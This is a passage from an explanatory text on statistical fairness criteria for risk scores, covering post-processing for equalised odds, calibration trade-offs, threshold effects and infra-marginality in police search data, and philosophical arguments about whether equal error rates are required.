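Approximate equalised odds still leaves a sizeable gap between groups' selection rates. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) gives a range for that gap. In the fraud example, exact equalised odds leaves a gap of 0.18. If each group's TPR and FPR can differ from the overall rates by up to 5%, the gap is between about 0.14 and 0.22. Closing it completely would take a tolerance of at least 22%.

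### Adjusting a finished predictor

An agency can achieve equalised odds without retraining its tool. The method of Hardt and colleagues changes some of the tool's decisions, using only each person's group and flag or score. The agency needs true outcomes to work out the adjustment, but not to apply it.

If the agency has only the tool's flags, it can cancel some of a group's flags at random or randomly flag some people the tool did not. On the ROC graph, cancelling flags moves the group's point towards (0, 0), and adding them moves it towards (1, 1). The agency then looks for a point that both groups can reach. There are usually many, and the best one depends on how serious each kind of error is. For two groups, the search is a linear program with four unknowns: the probabilities of a final flag for people the tool flagged and people it did not, in each group.

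In the second version of the fraud tool, for example, which has equal predictive values, the best adjustment when both kinds of error count equally cancels 13% of the flags in group A and flags one in six of the unflagged people in group B.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 480 | 417 | 160 | 167 |
| False positives | 120 | 104 | 40 | 167 |
| TPR | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
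| FPR | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Equalised odds now holds, but total errors have risen from 220 to about 388. Most of the increase comes from the agency flagging about 127 more honest people in group B.

Scores carry more information than flags, so adjusting them may reduce accuracy less. Each group gets its own threshold or, where that is not enough, a pair of thresholds. With a pair, the agency flags everyone above the upper threshold, nobody below the lower one, and people in between at random, with a fixed probability.

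COMPAS could get close to equalised odds in this way. In the data that Flores and colleagues used, flagging all high-risk Black defendants and a random 29% of medium-risk Black defendants would give an FPR of 22% and a TPR of 48%. Flagging all medium-risk and high-risk white defendants gave 22% and 50%. But the court would treat Black defendants with the same score differently at random, and would openly use race to set the cutoffs.

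Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted predictor is close to the best that satisfies equalised odds. It may still predict poorly. They recommend the adjustment only when better data and better features are no longer an option. *On Fairness and Calibration* cites work by Woodworth and colleagues showing that, under certain assumptions, adjusting a predictor after training gives worse results than necessary.

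### What each criterion cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of several fairness criteria from 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Asian, Black, Hispanic and White borrowers. A positive is someone who does not default, and a default means falling at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so lending to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have paid.

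| Rule for setting thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black borrowers who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than other borrowers who would not default. Equal opportunity removed that gap and reduced profit by 7.2% of the maximum. Equal selection rates reversed the gap and reduced profit by more than four times as much.

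Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for White borrowers, and equalised odds, unlike equal opportunity, does not let the lender use that extra accuracy.

These percentages are not a forecast for a real bank. The researchers counted a default on any account partly because such defaults are common enough to show the difference between the criteria clearly. At the usual cutoff for prime loans, 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% of new loans default. The costs also change with the break-even point, and in other settings the harm is not financial. In bail decisions, for example, it may be to public safety.

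### Calibration with one equal error rate

*On Fairness and Calibration* proves that an agency can keep its scores calibrated while equalising one error rate between groups, or one weighted sum of the two error rates, but not two different rates or sums unless prediction is perfect. These error rates are the generalised FPR and FNR, which use average scores.

The method makes the scores less informative for the group with the lower error. It picks some members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, because a random sample of the group contains fraudsters at the base rate. If the error is e₁ in the worse-predicted group and e₂ in the other, and would be e₀ in that other group if everyone in it received the base rate, the share of people to pick is

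α = (e₁ − e₂) / (e₀ − e₂).

In the three-score example, the generalised FNR is 0.206 in group A and 0.423 in group B. Giving everyone in A a score of 0.50 would raise A's rate to 0.50, so to match B's rate, the agency would have to give that score to a share α = 0.217 / 0.294, or 0.74, of A. It would then be ignoring what it knows about 740 of the 1,000 people in the group. The average score of honest people, which is the generalised FPR, would rise from 0.21 to 0.42 in A and stay at 0.11 in B, tripling the gap between the groups.

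The agency cannot equalise the generalised FPR instead. Honest people's scores average 0.206 in group A and 0.106 in group B, so it would have to raise B's average to 0.206. But if B is to stay calibrated, the average can rise only to 0.20, by giving everyone in B the group's base rate as their score.

The paper reports the same range of outcomes on real data. In predicting incomes above $50,000, the method equalised the generalised FNR between women and men but widened the gap in FPR. For heart disease, middle-aged and older patients already had nearly the same weighted error, so little had to change. For COMPAS, equalising the generalised FPR was infeasible because the original scores were not much more informative than the base rates.

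If the original scores are the best available and calibration must hold, no other method has lower error. The paper still objects that its method makes predictions strictly worse for one group and chooses at random which members are affected. It concludes that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) turn the first of these objections into a general criticism of the field. They argue that many fairness measures achieve equality by "levelling down", which makes every group worse off or brings the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. They blame the way researchers define fairness. If fairness means only equal performance across groups, lowering performance for one group counts as much as raising it for another. They call this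 "strict egalitarianism by default" and point out that it conflicts with the aim of improving life for disadvantaged groups.

The adjusted fraud tool is close to a pure case of this. Fraudsters in group A escape more often, honest people in group B are four times as likely as before to be flagged, and the only honest people who gain are the 16 in group A whose flags the agency cancels. The credit study shows a milder case, in which equalised odds made lending more cautious, so borrowers in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

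The incentive argument for equalised odds is a partial answer, and Hardt and colleagues make it for equal opportunity too. A lender that cares only about profit may not bother to predict well for a small group, and people in that group who would repay then lose out. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears the cost of its poor predictions and, unlike the borrowers, can improve them.

This argument defends levelling down only as a temporary penalty. It fails if better data do not exist, or if the people with worse predictions bear most of the burden while the agency bears little. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* finds that the field does not do the measurement or reporting needed to justify levelling down in practice, and proposes judging systems by the harms they cause. For the fraud tool, a rule based on harms might cap the share of honest people flagged in each group, which would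 never give the agency a reason to flag more honest people.

Another answer is to use equal-rate criteria to find problems, and to fix them by improving predictions for the group with the worse ones. Hardt and colleagues describe their criteria as a way to discover and measure concerns that need further scrutiny, and *On Fairness and Calibration* concludes that the most meaningful change to COMPAS would be more accurate predictions for Black defendants. An auditor who follows this advice needs each group's rates before and after any change, because a gap can close when one group's rates improve or when the other's get worse.

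## How thresholds and the spread of risk produce gaps

Better predictions do not always close a gap. Even a score equal to each person's true probability of fraud gives unequal error rates if the agency applies one threshold to groups whose risks are spread differently.

### One threshold, two groups

Take two new groups, C and D, with 1,000 people each. Their scores are perfectly calibrated and have only three values.

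| Risk | Group C: people (fraudsters) | Group D: people (fraudsters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 (10) | 600 (60) |
| 0.40 | 300 (120) | 300 (120) |
| 0.70 | 600 (420) | 100 (70) |
| All | 1,000 (550) | 1,000 (250) |

The agency flags everyone with a risk above 0.50.

| Rate | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 420 / 550 = 0.76 | 70 / 250 = 0.28 |
| FPR | 180 / 450 = 0.40 | 30 / 750 = 0.04 |
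| PPV | 420 / 600 = 0.70 | 70 / 100 = 0.70 |

An honest person in C is ten times as likely to be flagged as one in D, although the agency treats any two people with the same risk alike. The difference arises because 40% of honest people in C have a risk of 0.70, compared with 4% in D.

The PPVs match only because a single score lies above the threshold. Suppose 300 of the 600 people in C with a risk of 0.70 had a risk of 0.90 instead. The agency would flag the same 600 people under the same rule, but 480 of them would be fraudsters. C's PPV would rise to 0.80 while D's stayed at 0.70.

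Groups C and D have different base rates, but gaps can also arise between groups with the same base rate. A group of 500 people with a risk of 0.10 and 500 with a risk of 0.40 has the same base rate as D, 0.25, yet the agency would flag nobody in it.

TPR, FPR and PPV are averages that include people far from the decision threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the decision-maker applies the same standard to each group. Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, where the margin is the threshold.

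The spread of risk estimates also depends on how informative the data are. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that informative data push estimates towards 0 and 1, while uninformative data leave them clustered around the base rate. If the tool could no longer distinguish the people in D at 0.40 from those at 0.70, all 400 would get a score of 0.475. The scores would still be calibrated, but the agency would flag nobody in D. A decision-maker could discard data to spare a favoured group, and a calibration check would not reveal it.

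### Moving the threshold

The gaps between C and D change with the threshold, and they do not all change in the same direction.

| Threshold | TPR in C and D | FPR in C and D | PPV in C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.55 and 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 and 0.76 | 0.80 and 0.28 | 0.60 and 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 and 0.28 | 0.40 and 0.04 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Undefined |

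Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.50 more than doubles the difference in TPR, from 0.22 to 0.48, and removes the gap in PPV. The difference in FPR falls from 0.52 to 0.36, but the ratio rises from 2.9 to 10. When ProPublica tried a stricter cutoff for COMPAS, the difference in FPR also fell while the ratio rose. A developer who can choose which threshold to report can make a gap look small or large, so an auditor should ask for the rates at every threshold the agency might plausibly use.

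Two groups may have different error rates at every common threshold, except where the tool flags everybody or nobody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The evidence separates positives from negatives equally well in both, and the scores are calibrated. At every common threshold between those extremes, the group with the higher base rate has a higher FPR and a lower FNR.

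Separate thresholds can close this gap. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 for the group with the lower base rate raises its FPR to 26.9%, the same as the other group's. The same evidence implies a lower probability in a group where positives are rarer, so that group needs a lower threshold if both groups are to be flagged on equally strong evidence. But some people in that group are then flagged at a risk that would not get anyone flagged in the other.

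### Why hit rates can mislead

When people make the decisions, an outside observer cannot see the threshold. The outcome test is meant to infer it from hit rates, the shares of searches that find contraband. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple case where this fails. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. The hit rates are 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers even though the threshold is the same for both groups.

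Hit rates can also be equal even when police apply a double standard. Suppose the flags in the earlier example are police searches, and group C has 300 people at a risk of 0.90 and 300 at 0.70. If officers also search 200 people in C at a risk of 0.40, but nobody in D at that risk, their hit rate in C falls to 560 / 800 = 0.70, the same as in D.

Search rates and hit rates together can still mislead about which group faces the harsher standard. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. These rates suggest bias against red drivers in both situations. In the first, the standard is in fact harsher on red drivers, because officers search them above a risk of 30% and blue drivers above 35%. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so the standard is harsher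 on blue drivers.

In the second situation, blue drivers' risks are more widely spread, which makes the guilty easier to identify. Simoiu and colleagues consider such differences ordinary. For example, innocent people who expect discrimination may behave nervously, making them harder to tell apart from the guilty.

Risk categories such as low, medium and high can mislead in the same way. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that a category can have the same average risk in both groups only because someone set different cutoffs for them.

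### Estimating the threshold that officers used

Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together. It models a police stop in three steps:

1. The officer judges the driver's chance of carrying contraband. These chances follow a distribution for the driver's race in that police department.
2. The officer searches the driver if the chance is above the department's threshold for that race.
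3. The search finds contraband with that same chance.

A computer then looks for thresholds and distributions that would produce the observed search and hit rates. For each race in each department there are three unknowns (the average risk, its spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates. Four races and 100 departments therefore give 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. To reduce the unknowns to 606, the test assumes that each distribution combines an effect of race with an effect of department.

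The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Hit rates for White and Black drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated threshold for White drivers is about twice as high. Asian drivers have a lower hit rate than Black drivers, but their threshold is close to that of White drivers. In Raleigh, the estimated thresholds are 6% for Black drivers and 9% for White drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. The hit rates there would suggest bias against White drivers, because searches of Black drivers succeeded more often (16% against 13%).

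The pattern held in several checks. When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week, the thresholds barely differed. Counting only searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard, raised the thresholds to 40% for White drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The figures depend heavily on which searches are counted, but the thresholds were lower for Black and Hispanic drivers than for White and Asian drivers either way. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that officers might use lower thresholds when they suspect more serious contraband, which the data do not record.

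*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) introduced a faster version of the test, and *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applied threshold testing to stops across the United States. Gaebler and Goel object that the estimates depend on the assumed form of the model, because the data alone cannot determine the thresholds. They propose a simpler rule, which is to infer discrimination in searches only when a group has both a higher search rate and a lower hit rate. They prove that this inference is correct if one group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises, or only falls, as risk increases.

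Groups C and D meet this condition. With 300 of C's people at 0.90, D has the lower hit rate, but officers search D less often, so the combined rule does not indicate discrimination. The condition fails in the second situation with red and blue drivers, where both rates are misleading. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law exams, bail and policing. They applied their rule to 2.8 million stops by 56 agencies in California and found evidence of widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

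Another approach compares stops made in daylight with stops made after dark, when officers find it harder to see a person's race. The risk within each racial group should not change suddenly around sunset. But Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found that separate threshold tests for daylight and darkness produced very different risk distributions for the same group. Their own test requires each group to have the same risk distribution in both conditions and does not let a group's threshold rise after dark.

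In simulations, the new test detected more of the biased precincts than the standard one, though its threshold estimates were less accurate. The simulated data satisfied the new test's assumptions by design, so they are weak evidence that it would do better where those assumptions fail. The new test also found additional racial disparities in New York stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2012.

### Different thresholds for different groups

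An agency that uses an algorithm knows its own threshold and can set a different one for each group. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) looked for the best rule for detaining defendants before trial. They scored each rule by the number of violent crimes it prevents minus c times the number of people it detains. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their group.

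If detention rates or FPRs must be equal, the best rule still detains the riskiest people within each group, but the threshold generally differs between groups. In the fraud example, suppose FPRs must be equal and the agency flags ten people in D with a risk of 0.10 but leaves 30 with a risk of 0.70 unflagged. On average, the ten include nine honest people and one fraudster, while the 30 include nine honest people and 21 fraudsters. Flagging the 30 instead of the ten therefore leaves the FPR unchanged and catches 20 more fraudsters. The same kind of swap can improve any rule that flags lower-risk people while passing over higher-risk people in the same group.

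To raise D's FPR to C's 0.40, the agency would have to flag everyone in D with a risk of 0.40 and 100 people in D with a risk of 0.10. The 300 people in C with a risk of 0.40 would remain unflagged.

A third constraint requires equal detention rates among people with the same legitimate risk factors, such as prior convictions. The best thresholds then depend on those factors as well as on the group.

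The researchers estimated how much each constraint would reduce public safety, using 3,377 Black and White defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. They trained a new model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race. Every rule detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The table compares each rule with the one that prevents the most violent crime.

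| What must be equal | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rate | 17% | 9% |
| FPR | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rate, given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A low-risk defendant here is one who would be released under the rule that considers only public safety. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk defendant detained means that someone with a higher risk is released.

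The safety-only rule also has large gaps. It detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among those who would not commit a violent crime, the figures are 32% and 14%, respectively.

The estimates apply to this county, this model and this detention rate. They also rely on arrest data, which may miss crimes or record them unequally. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the harm from errors while keeping one threshold: collect better data, raise the threshold for everyone, or replace detention with supervision in the community.

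All these rules need reliable risk estimates. Benger and Ligett prove that if the scores used in their method of equalising both predictive values are wrong by at most 0.03, for example, the gaps in PPV and NPV cannot exceed 0.06. The gaps in their experiments were considerably smaller than this limit.

### The case against requiring equal error rates

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* develops these results into a broader critique. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. Equalising FPRs would then require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants. The paper reverses these two figures, but only the order given here fits its conclusion that the threshold for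 White defendants would be too strict.

According to the critique, such a change can hurt both groups. Some low-risk White defendants would be detained, and some high-risk Black defendants would be released, often into communities that would be harmed by their crimes.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also challenge the argument that equal error rates encourage better data collection. Their model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for White defendants, so worse predictions did not explain the higher FPR for Black defendants. They made the predictions for Black defendants worse by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The FPRs became equal only when the 76% figure had fallen to 57%, barely better than guessing. A developer required only to equalise FPRs could therefore meet the target by making predictions worse.

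A group's FPR can also fall because more low-risk people enter the data. Suppose 500 people with a risk of 0.10 join group C, 450 of them honest. At a threshold of 0.50, C's FPR falls from 0.40 to 0.20, although nothing has changed for the original members. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a crackdown on minor drug offences that mostly affects Black people. It would bring many defendants with little risk of violence into the system and so lower the Black FPR, even though it arguably harms the Black community.

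The expanded version by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) uses the example of diabetes screening, where people who are flagged get a helpful blood test. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans in its data have diabetes. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% gives an FPR of 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans. Equalising the FPRs would mean not testing some higher-risk people and testing some lower-risk people who would be better off without the test.

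The 2023 version also proves that, for almost every set of differing risk distributions, the best threshold rule has unequal FPRs and unequal selection rates. The theorem does not show that the gaps must be large, or that closing them must make decisions much worse. It also assumes that each decision can be made separately. When places are limited, as in college admissions, and decision-makers value both academic preparation and diversity, a rule with equal FPRs can sometimes be among the best available. Equalised odds is much harder to reconcile with those goals.

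Evidence is mixed on how much is lost in practice when decisions are adjusted to equalise error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 2021 on criminal-justice, education and housing programmes, which found that the loss was usually small. The result may depend on how researchers measure the loss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which covers eight domains, uses the drop in accuracy where it can be calculated. Accuracy gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, but a diabetes threshold of 1.5% implies that missing a case is about 66 times as harmful as an unnecessary test. A small drop in accuracy could therefore hide serious medical harm.

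## What a gap does and does not show about unfairness

Rates alone often cannot show whether a decision-maker used the same threshold for every group. More broadly, Hardt and colleagues proved that two scores that most people would judge very differently can have exactly the same joint distribution with outcome and group, so no observational measure can distinguish them.

### Two tools with identical gaps

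Suppose two agencies each have a fraud tool that gives one of four scores, and both end up with these results.

| Score | Group A: people (fraudsters) | Group B: people (fraudsters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 375 (300) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 250 (125) | 240 (120) |
| 0.20 | 375 (75) | 250 (50) |
| 0.06 | 0 | 510 (30) |

The base rates are still 0.50 and 0.20, and the scores are calibrated in both groups. If an agency flags everyone with a score above 0.40, the TPR is 0.85 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and the FPR is 0.40 and 0.15.

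The first agency's tool counts discrepancies in payment files. In both groups, 60% of fraudsters have many discrepancies, 25% have some and 15% have none. Among honest people, the shares are 15%, 25% and 60%. The tool then adjusts for group, because fraud is more common in A. A file with many discrepancies gets a score of 0.80 in A and 0.50 in B. With some discrepancies the scores are 0.50 and 0.20, and with none they are 0.20 and 0.06. Two people with identical files therefore get different scores if they are in different groups.

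The second agency's tool has no information about groups and uses only how unstable a person's income is. At the four levels of instability, 80%, 50%, 20% and 6% of people commit fraud, whichever group they belong to. Group A has more people with unstable incomes.

Both tools have the same TPRs, FPRs, PPVs and NPVs at any threshold, but the first looks like profiling, while the second does not seem directly discriminatory.

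The same change also closes the gap for both tools. If the agency flags everyone in B who scores 0.20 or more, both groups have a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.40, which satisfies equalised odds. For the first tool, this amounts to ignoring group and flagging everyone with at least some discrepancies. For the second, it means flagging people in B at an income level at which people in A are not flagged. Equal error rates are therefore no more conclusive about fairness than unequal ones.

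The original proof uses continuous scores. The group g and the outcome y are each +1 or −1. In the first situation, the odds that y = 1 are e^(2g), which gives base rates of 88% and 12%. A clue x equals y plus standard normal noise, and seeing x multiplies the odds by e^(2x), giving e^(2(g + x)). The best score is therefore g + x, which uses group membership directly. In the second situation, a feature such as wealth has the same distribution within each group as g + x had in the first, and the odds that y = 1 are e^(2 × wealth). The best score is wealth alone, but the joint distribution of group, outcome and score is the same in both situations.

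Adding the features to the data does not help by itself. A dataset could contain the group, the clue and wealth, with wealth always equal to g + x, and both explanations would still fit it.

### What causal accounts add

Causal accounts of fairness focus on how group membership comes to influence a decision. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus and colleagues object to any causal path from group to decision unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one that people accept as a legitimate reason for a difference. Their example is college admissions, where men and women may apply to different departments. If gender affects admission only through the choice of department, whether this is discrimination depends on whether that choice counts as a resolving variable. They also ask whether decisions would change if someone altered a proxy for group membership, such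 as a postcode that stands in for race.

Group affects the score directly in the first fraud tool and only through income in the second. Even with the second tool, someone has to decide whether income is an acceptable reason for scores to differ. If people in group A have unstable incomes because employers discriminate against them, the second tool passes on an existing injustice even though it has no information about groups.

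Causal accounts, however, rely on assumptions that the data may not confirm. Hardt and colleagues chose observational measures partly to avoid such assumptions. A simple experiment can replace some of them. An auditor could change only the group recorded on a file, which would alter the first tool's score but not the second's. This would not detect a tool that used a close substitute for group, such as the language a person speaks at home.

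### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require equal error rates or equal predictive values. In Hedden's thought experiment, each person gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. A predictor uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

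Room A contains 12 people whose coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 0.125 chance. Room B contains 10 people whose coins have a 0.60 chance and 10 whose coins have a 0.40 chance. If the coins land heads exactly as often as these probabilities imply, each room has 10 positives (people whose coins land heads) and 10 negatives.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
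| Average score of negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| FPR | 3 / 10 = 0.30 | 4 / 10 = 0.40 |
| FNR | 1 / 10 = 0.10 | 4 / 10 = 0.40 |
| PPV | 9 / 12 = 0.75 | 6 / 10 = 0.60 |
| NPV | 7 / 8 = 0.875 | 6 / 10 = 0.60 |
| FPR divided by FNR | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4 / 20 = 0.20 | 8 / 20 = 0.40 |
| Selection rate | 12 / 20 = 0.60 | 10 / 20 = 0.50 |
| Predicted positives per actual positive | 1.2 | 1.0 |

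All ten measures differ between the rooms, and only calibration within groups holds. Yet the predictor does not use room membership, and no other predictor could be expected to do better. Hedden concludes that none of the ten has to be equal for a predictor to be fair. The base rates are equal here, so the argument does not rely on the impossibility theorems. The gaps arise because Room A's coins are mostly further from the threshold, which is a case of infra-marginality.

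One counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary, so the argument succeeds if the predictor is fair. But it supports fewer conclusions about real groups. A random split of these 40 people would produce exactly these two rooms about once in 138 billion attempts. Smaller gaps would be common in randomly assigned rooms of 20, but gaps would shrink towards zero in rooms of many thousands. A large gap between large groups therefore needs an explanation other than luck. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and affects people's circumstances and behaviour.

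Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object in *People are not coins* that a coin's probability of landing heads is a property of that coin, because someone could toss it thousands of times. Nobody can release the same defendant thousands of times, so tools like COMPAS estimate a person's risk from what other people did. The paper compares this to a car insurer setting a driver's premium from the accidents of other people of the same age. They consider this wrong unless something justifies it, because it fails to treat the driver as an individual. The justification might require that errors harm different groups proportionately, which equalised odds could help to ensure.

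This reply shows at most that equalised odds could still be necessary for predictions about people, not that it is. In Hedden's second version of the example, an algorithm makes calibrated predictions about real behaviour, such as loan defaults, and people then go to rooms at random. Even if it is wrong to judge them by other people's behaviour, that wrong doesn't depend on which room they are in.

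Hedden's case for calibration is more tentative. If a score of 0.60 meant different risks in different groups, the predictor would seem to treat people differently because of their group. But suppose the coins have no labels, and every coin in one room has a 0.1 chance of heads while every coin in the other has a 0.3 chance. Calibrated predictions then have to depend on which room a coin is in. In that case, Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration and give up blindness to group membership.

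*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* also rejects calibration as a necessary condition for fairness, and is open in principle to correcting unequal FPRs. Calibration also depends on which groups the auditor checks. A score can be calibrated for groups A and B but not for men and women within them. If every set of people counted as a group, only a perfect predictor would pass, because the honest people who score 0.60 would be a group for whom that score is miscalibrated.

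### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that unequal FPRs are not unfair in themselves. Its example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course, where every paper deserves either an A or a B. A B counts as a flag, and in each section 80% of the papers given a B deserve one.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
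| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| FPR | 10% | 40% |

A student in Section 2 who deserved an A but got a B might complain that this was four times as likely there as in Section 1. Long answers that the student has no reason to prefer Section 1, because a B is wrong 20% of the time in both sections, and so has no complaint of unfairness between them. If the teacher had graded Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which only 75% were correct, the student should prefer Section 2, even though Section 1's FPR would still be only 15%.

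The 20% is the chance that a B is wrong, but the student is complaining about the chance that a good paper gets a B. Whether the student would have done better in Section 1 depends on how the gap arose. If the teacher applies one standard and more of Section 2's good papers are borderline, the student's paper would have got the same grade in either section, and Long is right. If the teacher reads Section 2's good papers less carefully, moving would have helped. Both cases produce the same table, so the argument needs information about causes that the rates do not contain. The grades also satisfy predictive parity but not parity of both predictive values, because an A is correct 90% of the time in Section 1 and 60% in Section 2.

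Long's other main argument is that equalising FPRs can require absurd changes. Suppose a programme gives cash to defendants with high COMPAS scores. Equalising FPRs would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. Equalising TPRs would have the same effect, because COMPAS also has a higher TPR for Black defendants. The argument therefore still applies if TPR is the right rate to compare when a high score brings help, as a defender of error rates might say.

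Long overstates the role of base rates by saying that a calibrated score with one threshold always gives the group with the higher base rate a higher FPR. This is common but not universal. Suppose half of group A's 1,000 people have a 0.98 risk of fraud and half have a 0.02 risk, while group B has 250 people at 0.60 and 750 at about 0.07. The base rate is 0.50 in A and 0.20 in B, but with a threshold of 0.50, the FPR is 0.02 in A and 0.125 in B.

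Long allows that the fair threshold may differ between groups, because it should reflect how bad each error is. If detention does more harm to Black defendants, a higher threshold for detaining them may be justified. A high FPR can also make each further error worse, for example if a community already has many members in jail who did not need to be there.

### Belief, action and the ratio of errors

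*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends a measure based on error rates. Hellman argues that equal predictive values help an investigator decide what to believe about a flagged person, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. An investigator who knows that a flag is correct 80% of the time in both groups must still decide whether to open a file, stop someone's benefits or do nothing. Error rates are relevant to that choice because they show how often a policy burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

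Hellman prefers to compare the balance between the two kinds of error in each group. On ProPublica's original figures, the FPR divided by the FNR is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants. Hellman treats a difference in this ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. A much higher ratio in one group may mean that the decision-maker is less concerned about wrongly flagging its members, that the data are biased, or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice.

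The ratio of false positives to false negatives depends on whether it is calculated from rates or numbers of people. In the original fraud tool, the FPR and FNR are both 0.20 in each group, so the ratio of rates is 1 in both. But the tool makes 100 false positives and 100 false negatives in group A, compared with 160 and 40 in group B, so the ratio of numbers is 1 in A and 4 in B. Room A and Room B also have different ratios, although the predictor uses the same error weights in both.

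Belief and action are also hard to separate. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best threshold is

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

An agency that considers missing a fraudster 1.5 times as bad as checking an honest person should flag everyone whose risk is above 1 / 2.5 = 0.40. To apply this rule, it needs accurate risk estimates. In Long's example, a COMPAS score of 8 means an 80% risk for White defendants but a 60% risk for Black defendants. A court that detained everyone with that score would in effect apply a lower threshold to Black defendants. Calibration therefore matters for fair action too, although it cannot determine how bad each kind of error is.

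As a remedy, Hellman proposes making the tool more accurate, if necessary by using race to decide which other information counts. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for White defendants than for Black defendants. A tool that used race in this way would fail a test that requires it to ignore group membership, but it could make fewer errors about both groups.

### When a flag brings a penalty

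Chouldechova shows how a gap in error rates becomes a gap in punishment. Suppose a court gives everyone with a high-risk flag the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, a share equal to the FPR gets the maximum, so their average penalty is

minimum + FPR × (maximum − minimum).

Subtracting one group's average from the other's leaves

gap in average penalty = (maximum − minimum) × gap in FPR.

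If defendants rated low-risk spent no time in jail and those rated high-risk spent 12 months, COMPAS's FPRs of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants would mean that, among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants spend about 2.6 months longer in jail on average. Among people who do reoffend, the gap in FNR gives a difference of about 2.4 months.

The gap remained even among people with few earlier offences, including those charged only with misdemeanours. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

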